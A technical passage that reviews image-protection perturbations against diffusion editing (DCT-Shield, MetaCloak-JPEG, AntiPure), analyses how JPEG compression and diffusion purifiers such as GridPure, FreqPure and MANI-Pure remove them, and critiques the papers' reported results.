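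The loss depends strongly on the quality setting. The table gives the restored coefficient when an 8-level pattern starts from zero.

| Coefficient | Before compression | Quality 50 | Quality 75 | Quality 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,3) | 32 | 38 | 30 | 32 |
| (4,4) | 32 | 0 | 34 | 28 |
| (7,7) | 32 | 0 | 50 | 40 |

At quality 75, even the finest pattern survives, and rounding increases its amplitude from 8 levels to 12.5.

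These examples give every pattern the same amplitude. A budget that follows visibility thresholds allows more change at high frequencies, which can reverse the result. With Deng and Karam's doubled limits, the largest change at (1,3) is 6.32, less than half the quantization step of 19, so JPEG removes it at quality 50. The largest change at (7,7) is 68.8, more than half the step of 99, so it survives. Of the 64 limits, 13 are large enough for a change to survive when the original coefficient is zero. Ten of these are at fairly low frequencies and three are at the highest. Most changes in the middle band don't survive, because the quantization steps there are large compared with the visibility thresholds.

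Without the doubling, changes exactly at the threshold survive in 4 of the 64 coefficients at quality 50, 12 at quality 75 and 60 at quality 90. A perturbation in a smooth area can therefore stay hidden and survive compression in most coefficients at quality 90, but in only a few at quality 50.

Textured areas can hide larger changes. In the earlier example of gravel or foliage, masking raised the threshold at (1,3) to about 35. JPEG's step at quality 50 stays at 19, so a change of 20 can survive compression and still be hard to see.

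### DCT-Shield

Bala and colleagues designed DCT-Shield to stop diffusion models from editing a photograph. It limits each change to a multiple of the coefficient's JPEG step instead of using a fixed frequency band, so the step table plays the same role as Deng and Karam's matrix of visibility limits.

The method first carries out JPEG's steps up to and including the rounding, at a chosen quality, Qalg. This produces an array of whole numbers, α. It then adds the perturbation δ and decodes the sum into a picture:

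x′ = decode( α + δ ), with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

Next, the encoder of a diffusion model turns x′ into a latent, the smaller array of numbers that the model edits in place of the pixels. Gradient steps adjust δ to minimise the latent's norm, so the model works from a misleading description of the picture. By default, Qalg is 95, ε is 1, and the optimisation runs for 1,000 steps.

DCT-Shield adds δ after the rounding, so it only needs gradients through the decoding, which is smooth. The gradient through the rounding is zero almost everywhere, because a small change to a coefficient usually leaves the rounded number the same. The algorithm in *Supplementary for DCT-Shield* (2025) also takes signs and applies the budget to coefficients, as Anti-Tamper Perturbation's corrected update does, so neither operation causes leakage.

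Bala and colleagues require ε to be at least 1 so that a stored coefficient can reach the next whole number. If δ raises a stored 4 to only 4.3, compressing the picture again at the same quality restores the 4, whereas a change to 5 is kept. Anything above half a step would round to the new number, and they also tested a limit of 0.8, but a full step leaves a margin for the small errors that arise when the picture is saved with whole pixel values.

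The quality setting, Qalg, determines how much compression the protection can withstand. According to the supplement, protection made at quality q holds when an attacker compresses the picture at quality q or higher, because higher quality means quantization steps that are the same size or smaller. There is no such assurance at lower quality. For example, at coefficient (1,3), a change of one step at quality 95 is only 2, while the step at quality 75 is 10.

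A lower Qalg makes the protection more durable but also easier to see. The table compares one full step with the visibility thresholds above.

| Qalg | One step at (1,3) | Multiple of threshold | One step at (7,7) | Multiple of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 2 | 0.6 | 10 | 0.3 |
| 75 | 10 | 3.2 | 50 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 19 | 6.0 | 99 | 2.9 |

At quality 95, no luminance step exceeds its threshold by more than about a quarter, although many changes at once are easier to see than one. At quality 50, a full step is clearly visible in smooth areas at both frequencies.

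CCITT describes pictures compressed with half the printed steps (about quality 75) as usually "nearly indistinguishable" from the original. DCT-Shield could still be visible at that setting. Rounding moves a coefficient by at most half a step, and evenly spread rounding errors have a root mean square of 0.29 steps. A perturbation that moves every coefficient by a full step has 12 times as much energy as those errors.

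The rule about quality also assumes that the 8×8 blocks stay in the same place. Cropping a few pixels from the left edge or resizing the picture before compression would move the block boundaries, so a change of exactly one step in the old blocks would no longer be one step in the new ones.

### Luminance-only and region-mask variants

JPEG shrinks the colour channels and rounds them coarsely, so changes to colour are less likely to survive. The luminance-only variant does not alter these channels, which reduces the number of adjustable coefficients for a 512 × 512 picture from 393,216 to 262,144. This is a third of the number of values that a pixel-based method has to adjust.

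The supplement compares the luminance-only variant with the full version, which also uses colour, at several settings of Qalg. The full version protected pictures better before compression for the same visibility, as measured by LPIPS, but the luminance-only variant was consistently better after compression and so suits an owner who expects heavy compression.

The region-mask variant restricts changes by location rather than frequency, confining them to the blocks that cover a chosen part of the picture. It is meant to prevent inpainting, in which someone keeps a person from a photograph and has a generator fill in a new background. On 56 pictures, with Qalg at 90, edits of the masked version had an LPIPS distance of 0.547 from edits of the original, compared with 0.532 for the full version and 0.518 for DiffusionGuard, a method designed for inpainting. Raters also rated the masked version's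 protection higher than DiffusionGuard's, at 4.12 versus 3.96 out of 5.

DiffusionGuard did slightly better on a score of how well the edit matched the instruction, at 0.664 against 0.674 (lower is better). Unprotected pictures scored 0.704, so neither method changed the result much by this measure.

### DCT-Shield's results

In the 150-picture benchmark mentioned earlier, the editor was InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that follows written instructions. PhotoGuard, like DCT-Shield, attacks the encoder.

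The first table compares protected pictures with the originals, so a small difference is good.

| Method | LPIPS | FID | SSIM | PSNR | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 0.353 | 148.9 | 0.750 | 27.1 | 2.35 |
| Mist | 0.362 | 104.3 | 0.730 | 26.6 | 2.12 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.284 | 57.8 | 0.829 | 28.3 | 3.96 |
| SDS(−) | 0.335 | 86.4 | 0.728 | 27.8 | 3.65 |
| DCT-Shield | 0.267 | 35.0 | 0.822 | 27.6 | 4.22 |

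The second table compares edits of protected pictures with edits of the originals, so here a large difference means strong protection.

| Method | LPIPS | FID | SSIM | PSNR | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 0.561 | 278.8 | 0.498 | 13.2 | 3.44 |
| Mist | 0.534 | 288.6 | 0.504 | 16.6 | 2.45 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.679 | 336.7 | 0.450 | 12.5 | 4.16 |
| SDS(−) | 0.681 | 313.7 | 0.452 | 12.7 | 4.02 |
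| DCT-Shield | 0.684 | 316.4 | 0.448 | 12.2 | 4.35 |

DCT-Shield has the best human ratings in both tables, but PhotoGuard does better on some other measures, with higher PSNR and SSIM for its protected pictures and higher FID for its edits. On most measures, DCT-Shield protects only very slightly better than PhotoGuard and SDS(−). The stronger case for DCT-Shield is that it provides similar protection with less visible noise.

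Forty-two people each reviewed 30 samples per task. They rated DCT-Shield's pictures closer to the originals than PhotoGuard's, even though DCT-Shield's PSNR was 0.7 decibels lower, which means its changes had about 18% more energy. This is evidence that the placement of a change can matter more than its total size, although the two methods differ in more than their frequencies.

Much of DCT-Shield's extra energy is probably in colour. If every luminance coefficient moved by a full step at quality 95, pixels would change by 6.7 grey levels (root mean square), whereas a PSNR of 27.6 corresponds to 10.6 levels. Colour would then account for more than half of the energy. JPEG's colour steps are small for gradual changes and large for fine ones, which suits the eye's weak sensitivity to fine colour detail.

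To show that DCT-Shield's protection survives JPEG compression, Bala and colleagues give the example of a request to turn a Bengal cat black. DCT-Shield still spoiled the edit at JPEG qualities of 95, 85, 75 and 65, whereas most of the older methods failed, especially at the lower qualities.

A later comparison by another group, *SPIN* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), is less favourable to the protection itself. It tested ten methods on 500 pictures and had two AI models judge whether each edit had failed or come out badly degraded. On InstructPix2Pix, DCT-Shield succeeded 77% of the time, PhotoGuard's encoder attack 83%, and the group's own method, also called SPIN, 94%. On Stable Diffusion 3, the figures were 70%, 58% and 90%, in the same order. When the instructions differed from those used to build the protection, DCT-Shield and PhotoGuard were within two points of each other on both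 editing models.

Gu and colleagues leave DCT-Shield out of their visibility table, so its lower success may reflect a weaker perturbation. They also don't test JPEG compression, so SPIN's advantage may not survive it.

### MetaCloak-JPEG

*MetaCloak-JPEG* protects portraits against DreamBooth using an ordinary pixel budget of 8/255, without restricting the changes to a chosen frequency band. The optimisation repeatedly compresses the protected picture and measures the effect on the generator, so it can find changes that survive compression.

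This requires a gradient through the rounding. MetaCloak-JPEG uses a straight-through estimator, which rounds normally during compression but treats the rounding as having a slope of 1 when calculating the gradient. With a step of 10, compression turns coefficients of 43 and 44 into 40, but the estimator calculates the gradient as if raising the coefficient from 43 to 44 also raised the restored value by 1.

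An older solution replaces the rounding with a smooth curve. For a coefficient already divided by its step, the cubic version is

s(x) = round(x) + ( x − round(x) )³

For x = 4.4, this gives 4.064, close to the correct 4. *JPEG Inspired Deep Learning* (2024) attributes the polynomial approach to Shin and Song (2017). The slope of the cubic is 0 at whole numbers and rises to 0.75 halfway between them, so the optimiser responds most to coefficients close to a rounding boundary, where a small push is enough to change the stored number. The straight-through estimator gives 4.01 and 4.49 the same slope, even though the second is much easier to move to 5. However, the straight-through estimator produces the exact compressed picture, while the cubic can put each coefficient off by up to 0.125 of a step.

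MetaCloak-JPEG incorrectly claims to be the first method to make adversarial perturbations resistant to JPEG by passing gradients through compression. *TAFIM* (2021) had already compared three approximations of JPEG's rounding step for perturbations that protect faces from manipulation, and *Differentiable JPEG* (Reich, Debnath and colleagues, 2024) used its differentiable version of the compressor for adversarial attacks. Using the straight-through estimator for this purpose may still be new.

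The optimisation takes 200 steps. Each step averages the gradients from four randomly altered copies of the picture and moves every pixel by 0.5 levels in the direction of the averaged gradient's sign. The alterations include JPEG compression, blurring, flipping and cropping. According to the text, about 70% of them involve compression, but the published probabilities add up to 85%.

Training begins with light compression because heavy rounding makes the gradients noisy. Under the formula, the minimum quality falls from 95 to 50 over the first half of the run. But the reported minimum was still 52 at step 190, which suggests that the decrease was spread over the whole run. If so, training included heavy compression much less often than it would have under the formula.

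### Survival by coefficient

MetaCloak-JPEG measures how much of each coefficient's magnitude remains after compression at qualities 50, 75 and 90. The coefficient for the flat pattern, at (0,0), kept about 95% or more at all three qualities. For the other low-frequency coefficients, with u + v up to 2, the paper's text gives 80–90%, but a caption gives at least 95%. At quality 50, the high-frequency zone as a whole kept 56.5%, compared with 15–20% in its highest-frequency corner.

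These percentages can overstate how much of a perturbation survives. If a coefficient of 1,024 has a quantization step of 16 and a perturbation raises it to 1,029, JPEG rounds it back to 1,024. This removes the entire perturbation, even though the coefficient keeps more than 99% of its magnitude.

A calculation from the step table gives a more direct answer. MetaCloak-JPEG's finished pictures have a PSNR of 32.7 decibels, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 5.9 grey levels. If this change had equal energy at all 64 luminance frequencies, it would alter each coefficient by 5.9. Starting from zero, a change of that size survives at the following numbers of coefficients:

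| Quality | Coefficients where a change of 5.9 survives | Largest step among them |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 of 64 | 11 |
| 75 | 16 of 64 | 11 |
| 90 | 33 of 64 | 11 |

The 16 patterns that survive at quality 75 all vary fairly slowly. An optimiser that accounts for compression should therefore move energy towards them, and MetaCloak-JPEG reports that its perturbations do concentrate at low and middle frequencies.

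The paper also tracks a survival score for the whole perturbation. It subtracts the compressed original from the compressed protected picture and compares the result with the perturbation before compression:

survival = √( cosine similarity × length ratio )

The length ratio can't exceed 1. The score rose from about 35% to 91.3%. Taking the square root makes these figures higher than the underlying product, which rose from about 0.12 to about 0.83. The improvement is large either way, and this score is better evidence than the coefficient percentages because it measures the perturbation itself.

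### Protection after compression

MetaCloak-JPEG measures protection by the generator's denoising loss, which is its error when removing noise from the protected picture. A higher loss should make the person's face harder for the generator to learn. The paper compares its method with PhotoGuard on four portraits, using the same pixel budget for both, and reports averages over eight random samples.

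| Quality | Original picture | PhotoGuard | MetaCloak-JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.123 | 0.269 | 0.481 |
| 90 | 0.238 | 0.215 | 0.304 |
| 75 | 0.185 | 0.171 | 0.303 |
| 60 | 0.156 | 0.304 | 0.320 |
| 50 | 0.241 | 0.194 | 0.339 |

MetaCloak-JPEG had the highest loss at all nine qualities tested, on average about 0.12 above PhotoGuard's. But the measurements are noisy, with a standard deviation often above 0.1, and the loss for the unprotected pictures jumped up and down as the quality fell. The advantage over PhotoGuard was only 0.016 at quality 60. It was largest, at 0.212, at quality 100, which is the lightest compression tested, although the paper says that the largest gains came with heavy compression.

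The measure also favours MetaCloak-JPEG, which optimises the denoising loss directly, while PhotoGuard optimises changes to the encoder's output. The paper doesn't yet include pictures from DreamBooth models trained on the protected portraits, and it acknowledges that a higher loss may not prevent a convincing fake. Its results are stronger evidence that the perturbation survives compression than that it protects the people pictured.

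### The visible cost of concentrating on slow patterns

MetaCloak-JPEG measures visibility by PSNR, scoring 32.7 dB compared with 32.3 dB for PhotoGuard. The paper treats anything above 28 dB as imperceptible. This threshold is too low, because PhotoGuard's images exceeded it in Bala and colleagues' test and still averaged only 3.96 out of 5 for similarity to the originals.

PSNR also doesn't reflect the method's main side effect, which is to move energy towards frequencies that people see well. Suppose all the energy from the earlier calculation goes into the 16 low-frequency coefficients that survived at quality 75. Each then changes by 11.8 instead of 5.9. All 16 now survive even at quality 50, but 13 exceed Deng and Karam's visibility thresholds, by a factor of up to 3.7.

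Real perturbations are less concentrated than this, and hair or skin texture would hide part of the change. Measuring how much is hidden would require viewer ratings, or at least SSIM and LPIPS scores, but MetaCloak-JPEG reports none of these.

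## Surviving purification by diffusion models: AntiPure and the purifiers it faces

JPEG rounds each coefficient to a multiple of a known step, so the designer of a perturbation can calculate which changes will survive. Diffusion purifiers are harder to predict because they add random noise to a picture, then use a trained network to turn the result back into a natural-looking photograph. The network redraws whatever the noise has hidden, and AntiPure exploits this redrawing to make the purifier damage the picture.

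### How noise removes a perturbation

The basic method is DiffPure, from 2022. As Yang and colleagues write it, the first step is

x(t) = √ᾱ(t) · x + √(1 − ᾱ(t)) · n

Here x is the picture and n is random noise, drawn independently at each pixel. The value ᾱ(t) falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as t rises from 1 to 1,000. A purifier stops adding noise early, while the picture is still recognisable. The network then removes the noise in small steps. With the schedule in *MANI-Pure*, 10 steps add noise of about 5.6 grey levels (root mean square), 50 steps add 22 and 100 steps add 41.

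The noise is equally strong in every DCT coefficient, but a photograph's coefficients vary in size. The smooth block in the earlier comparison of masks and envelopes had coefficients of 20 in the low band, 2 in the middle band and 1 in the high band. Noise of 5.6 levels is small compared with the low-band coefficients but larger than the others, so it obscures the fine detail first.

If a coefficient typically has size s and the noise has size σ, a simple denoiser that makes the best linear estimate multiplies the noisy coefficient by s²/(s² + σ²). The perturbation shrinks by the same factor because the denoiser cannot separate it from the picture.

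| Noise | Low band, s = 20 | Middle band, s = 2 | High band, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 93% kept | 11% | 3% |
| 50 steps | 45% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 100 steps | 18% | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| 10 steps, repeated 20 times | 23% | 0% | 0% |

Even after the lightest purification, the network supplies nearly all the fine detail. Heavier or repeated noise makes it redraw most of the low-frequency content too. A real network also uses the surrounding picture, so it can recover more of the true content than this and keep less of the perturbation. But broad shading often has coefficients far above 20, which survive better.

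More noise therefore removes more of the perturbation but also more of the picture. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* reports this trade-off for DiffPure on ImageNet, with PGD at 4/255. Raising the noise from 20% to 30% of the full schedule improved accuracy on attacked images from 40.6% to 48.2%. Raising it further to 40% reduced that accuracy to 41.7% and reduced accuracy on clean images from 72.9% to 61.7%.

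### The bands GridPure alters

GridPure, from 2024, adapts DiffPure to the larger pictures used to train image generators. It works on overlapping squares of the picture, adds only a little noise each time, and repeats this 20 times by default. It also mixes part of its earlier results into later ones to limit damage to the picture.

Li and colleagues found that GridPure, unlike resizing, mainly alters low frequencies. To measure this, they took the 16×16 block DCT of pictures before and after each treatment, subtracted one from the other, and mapped the "average normalized variance" of the differences. The last row of the table suggests that GridPure reaches low frequencies because repeated light noise can wear away changes that a single pass would leave. A low-frequency mask that survives resizing may therefore fail against GridPure.

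The measurement supports this warning but not a general rule. Li and colleagues publish coloured maps without numbers and don't explain the normalisation, which could matter a great deal. A 10% change to a low-frequency coefficient of 20 is a difference of 2, twice the size of a high-frequency coefficient of 1. Without a correction for this, many methods that redraw a picture would seem to alter low frequencies most. The contrast with resizing is more informative, if both maps use the same normalisation.

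The maps also cover only two treatments, and they show how the picture changes, not how much of a perturbation remains. That was enough for Anti-Tamper Perturbation, which only has to detect purification, but how much remains matters more for a perturbation that has to resist purification.

### Attacking the purifier instead of the generator

Yang and colleagues consider a forger who purifies someone's photographs and then trains DreamBooth on them. Ideally, a protective perturbation would still disrupt that training after purification. Finding one means calculating gradients through the purifier, which takes a lot of memory. Five denoising steps with a 2 GB model needed up to 25 GB.

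The noise also makes the outcome unpredictable. Yang and colleagues purified a clean picture and its attacked version 100 times each, with 50 and then 100 steps of noise. The purified results differed from one another far more than the two starting pictures did, and the two sets of results became harder to tell apart with more noise.

They therefore chose a different goal, to make the purifier change the picture as much as possible:

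maximise ‖ Pure(x + δ) − (x + δ) ‖∞

If an attack on the purifier worked, the forger would train the generator on a damaged picture. But the purifier is harder to attack than the generator. Stable Diffusion, the usual target, has an encoder that is easy to disrupt, while the purifier works on pixels and has no such encoder. Training on protected pictures can also corrupt what the generator learns, whereas the purifier's weights stay fixed. Finally, a diffusion model settles a picture's overall structure at high noise levels that purification never reaches. Yang and colleagues conclude that an attack on the purifier can change only fine detail.

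That conclusion is consistent with Li and colleagues' maps. Shifting the shading by a few grey levels may erase a low-frequency perturbation, but it won't change the shape of a face.

### AntiPure's two extra terms

AntiPure uses PGD to increase a loss with three parts:

L = L_noise + 0.5 · e^(ᾱ(t)−1) · L_freq + 0.5 · exp(L_time)

L_noise is the purifier's error in estimating the noise.

The frequency term, L_freq, works as follows:

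1. Add noise to the protected picture for a random number of steps within the purifier's range.
2. Use the network's noise estimate to calculate its prediction of the clean picture.
3. Divide this prediction into square patches and take the DCT of each.
4. Average the coefficients whose indices are both in the upper half of the range, and squash the result to a value between 0 and 1.

Increasing this value strengthens fine detail in the purifier's output, and the perturbation can use any frequency to do so. The average keeps the coefficients' signs, so +5 and −5 cancel out. The term therefore rewards positive coefficients in every patch rather than strong detail in general, which probably explains the uniform grid pattern that Yang and colleagues describe.

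The third term concerns the step number, which the network takes as an input because it indicates how much noise the picture contains:

L_time = −‖ n̂(x(t), 999) − n̂(x(t), t) ‖²

Here n̂ is the network's noise estimate. The term compares the estimate for the correct step with the estimate for step 999, where almost none of a picture would remain. Raising L_time brings the two estimates closer, so the network adjusts less to the actual noise level.

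Yang and colleagues tested the terms separately. The table shows the results after purification and DreamBooth training. Lower identity similarity and higher FID mean stronger protection.

| Loss | CelebA-HQ: identity similarity, FID | VGGFace2: identity similarity, FID |
|---|---|---|
| Noise error only | 0.629, 69.1 | 0.596, 76.3 |
| With the frequency term | 0.625, 65.7 | 0.564, 74.9 |
| With the timestep term | 0.649, 74.4 | 0.590, 76.8 |
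| With both | 0.611, 81.2 | 0.548, 90.8 |

The frequency term alone clearly reduced identity similarity on VGGFace2 but hardly reduced it on CelebA-HQ, and it lowered FID on both datasets. Most of the gain in FID appeared only with both terms, so the choice of a high band alone does not explain AntiPure's results.

### Protection after purification

For the main test, Yang and colleagues protected four pictures of each of 50 people per dataset. They purified the pictures with two rounds of 20 GridPure iterations, then trained DreamBooth on them. The baselines were AdvDM, Mist, Anti-DreamBooth and SimAC, a later variant of Anti-DreamBooth. BRISQUE measures a picture's quality without a reference image, and higher values mean worse quality.

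| Method | CelebA-HQ: identity similarity, FID, BRISQUE | VGGFace2: identity similarity, FID, BRISQUE |
|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 0.656, 77.5, 31.3 | 0.592, 83.9, 37.4 |
| Mist | 0.669, 70.2, 37.0 | 0.594, 78.3, 43.6 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.642, 78.8, 31.8 | 0.594, 90.3, 38.4 |
| SimAC | 0.673, 67.4, 33.7 | 0.605, 75.2, 40.3 |
| AntiPure | 0.611, 81.2, 43.6 | 0.548, 90.8, 46.0 |

AntiPure did best on every measure, but the protection was modest. It reduced identity similarity on CelebA-HQ by only about 12% from 0.694, the value without protection or purification. The face detector failed no more often than it did without protection. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not hide who the person is. They expect viewers to recognise the fakes by their speckled skin and patches of abnormal texture, but didn't test this.

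The experiment also has no results for unprotected pictures purified with GridPure, which can degrade pictures by itself. SimAC's scores give a rough upper limit for this degradation. They suggest that purification could account for much of the rise in FID and BRISQUE, but for at most a quarter of the fall in identity similarity on CelebA-HQ.

The number of iterations changes which method protects better. The table gives identity similarity and FID on CelebA-HQ.

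| GridPure iterations | Anti-DreamBooth | AntiPure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.602, 124.6 | 0.636, 54.5 |
| 20 | 0.635, 84.8 | 0.627, 60.0 |
| 30 | 0.647, 81.2 | 0.608, 68.8 |
| 40 | 0.639, 77.3 | 0.599, 78.2 |

More purification weakens Anti-DreamBooth but strengthens AntiPure, as AntiPure's design would suggest, so a forger would do better against AntiPure by purifying lightly. Yang and colleagues present AntiPure as a complement to perturbations that target the generator, but they don't test the two together under a shared budget.

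The advantage in identity similarity held with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole generator, and with an older version of Stable Diffusion. But both tests changed the generator, and AntiPure targets the purifier. AntiPure assumes full access to that purifier, and Yang and colleagues leave transfer to unknown purifiers for future work. This is a serious limitation in practice, because the owner has to publish the picture before the forger chooses how to purify it.

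### High frequencies for purifiers, low frequencies for JPEG

In the earlier comparison on CelebA-HQ, AntiPure had the lowest LPIPS with AlexNet features but not with VGG features. On VGGFace2 it had the lowest with both, scoring 0.176 with AlexNet (against 0.215 for SimAC) and 0.388 with VGG (against 0.392 for AdvDM). Yang and colleagues credit the frequency term for avoiding low-frequency changes. That is plausible, but they report no LPIPS scores for AntiPure without the term, no PSNR and no viewer ratings.

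A rough calculation suggests that perturbations in the high band are less visible. In an 8×8 block, changing every pixel by AntiPure's full budget of 8 levels gives a squared length of 4,096. Dividing this equally among the 16 coefficients with both indices in the upper half gives each a magnitude of 16. Only 6 of the 16 would exceed Deng and Karam's thresholds before doubling, and none by more than a factor of two.

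JPEG compression at quality 75 would remove the same changes from a smooth block, because the smallest luminance quantisation step among these 16 coefficients is 34 and all the changes round to zero. At quality 90 they all survive. The advice to favour low frequencies against JPEG therefore conflicts with AntiPure's emphasis on fine detail, and a forger could compress a picture before purifying it.

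The actual perturbation isn't confined to this band, so it may survive better than calculated. Yang and colleagues saved the protected CelebA-HQ pictures as JPEG files and blame compression for the weaker results on that dataset, but AntiPure still outperformed the other methods. The paper doesn't give the JPEG quality setting, so it is unclear how much compression the method withstands.

### Purifiers that treat frequencies differently

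Newer purifiers try to avoid damaging content that the perturbation has barely touched. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* introduces one called FreqPure. At each denoising step, FreqPure replaces the low-frequency amplitudes in the network's prediction of the clean image with those of the input. It also keeps the low-frequency phases within a set range of the input's, and leaves the rest of the prediction unchanged.

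On CIFAR-10, with a WideResNet classifier, FreqPure reached 92.2% accuracy on clean images and 59.4% against PGD at 8/255. DiffPure reached 90.1% and 56.8%. The gap was larger against AutoAttack, where FreqPure reached 77.4% and DiffPure 63.6%.

MANI-Pure combines FreqPure with a change to the added noise. It divides the input's spectrum into bands, eight in the best-performing version, and calculates the average amplitude M of each. A band then gets the weight

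w = 1 / (M^γ + ε₀)

where ε₀ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With γ = 1.6, a band with an amplitude of 20 gets less than 1% of the weight of a band with an amplitude of 1. The aim is to add most noise at high frequencies, where photographs are weak and ordinary perturbations stand out.

The published formula doesn't achieve this. It converts the weights into a map W of noise strengths, one for each pixel, and multiplies independent random noise by that map. The expected energy of the result is the same at every frequency, because it equals the sum of the squared strengths, ΣW(i,j)². So the map can concentrate noise in particular parts of the picture but not at particular frequencies. Multiplying the noise's spectrum by the weights would do what the paper describes.

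FreqPure also accounts for most of the improvement when the components are tested separately. The baseline had 85.6% accuracy against PGD. Adding only the new noise raised this to 86.3%, adding only FreqPure raised it to 90.2%, and adding both raised it to 91.0%. The difference between FreqPure alone and both together is about four of the 512 test images.

These figures are for CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text. MANI-Pure's results varied widely between classifiers:

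| Classifier and images | Clean, no purifier | Clean, purified | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, CIFAR-10 | 94.7% | 94.1% | 91.0% | 92.2% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 96.5% | 92.6% | 61.3% | 78.7% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 76.0% | 70.3% | 60.0% | 61.8% |
| CLIP, ImageNet | 74.9% | 73.1% | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The 91% figure needs caution. MANI-Pure ran PGD for 10 steps, while the FreqPure paper used 200 on CIFAR-10. In the WideResNet comparison, MANI-Pure's figures for FreqPure are identical to those in the FreqPure paper. This suggests that MANI-Pure copied them and may have tested its own method against a weaker attack. Accuracy was also higher against AutoAttack than against PGD in every row, although AutoAttack is meant to be harder. One likely reason is that MANI-Pure used the standard version of AutoAttack, while the FreqPure paper used the version for randomised defences.

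### When the perturbation is in another band

FreqPure and MANI-Pure both assume that perturbations leave low frequencies almost intact. A perturbation confined to low frequencies would violate that assumption, and FreqPure would copy the changed amplitudes back into the picture at every step. In the simple model above, 100 steps of noise leave 18% of a low-frequency change, but copying the amplitudes could restore much of the rest. Neither paper tests such a perturbation.

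Older defences have a similar gap. According to *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026), previous frequency-based methods clean only the high band and are unlikely to remove the large blocks of colour in printed adversarial patches.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary diffusion purification works across frequency bands. In *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, Amerehi and Healy (2025) changed the amplitudes, phases or pixel values of ImageNet pictures, separately and in combination. The perturbations were mainly high-frequency for ResNet-50 and mainly middle- to low-frequency for the transformers ViT-B and Swin-B. The table gives average accuracy over all these attacks.

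| Classifier | Attacked | Attacked, then purified | Clean, then purified |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.5% | 65.6% | 70.1% |
| ViT-B | 0.9% | 74.7% | 76.0% |
| Swin-B | 0.01% | 77.3% | 78.8% |

After purification, the attacks lowered the two transformers' accuracy by less than two percentage points, so the lower-frequency perturbations did not survive any better. But the attack's loss included only the classifier, not the purifier, and strongly penalised large changes, and no mask confined the perturbations to one band. These results show that DiffPure removes weak perturbations not designed to withstand it, which is easier than stopping a deliberate low-frequency attack.

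DiffBreak, a 2025 attack, was such a test. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) write in *TARO* that its low-frequency perturbations can "collapse standard diffusion purification". This is the strongest evidence that purifiers' good results against standard attacks don't carry over to other bands. Frequency may not be the only cause. DiffBreak also uses a perceptual measure to guide its changes, and its developers were among those who found that earlier tests had miscalculated gradients through purifiers.

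Wesego and Rooshenas's own purifier, TARO, combines predictions made at different noise levels. In the version with two levels, the target is

u = u_c + γ · (u_f − u_c)

where u_c is the prediction from heavy noise and u_f the one from light noise. If a pixel is 100 in the first and 104 in the second, γ = 0.5 gives 102 and γ = 1.5 gives 106. Heavy noise suppresses more of the perturbation, and light noise keeps more of the picture's detail. TARO worked less well against attacks that limit the perturbation's overall length than against those that limit each pixel. Wesego and Rooshenas attribute this to smoother, more widely spread changes, which the heavy-noise prediction doesn't fully correct.
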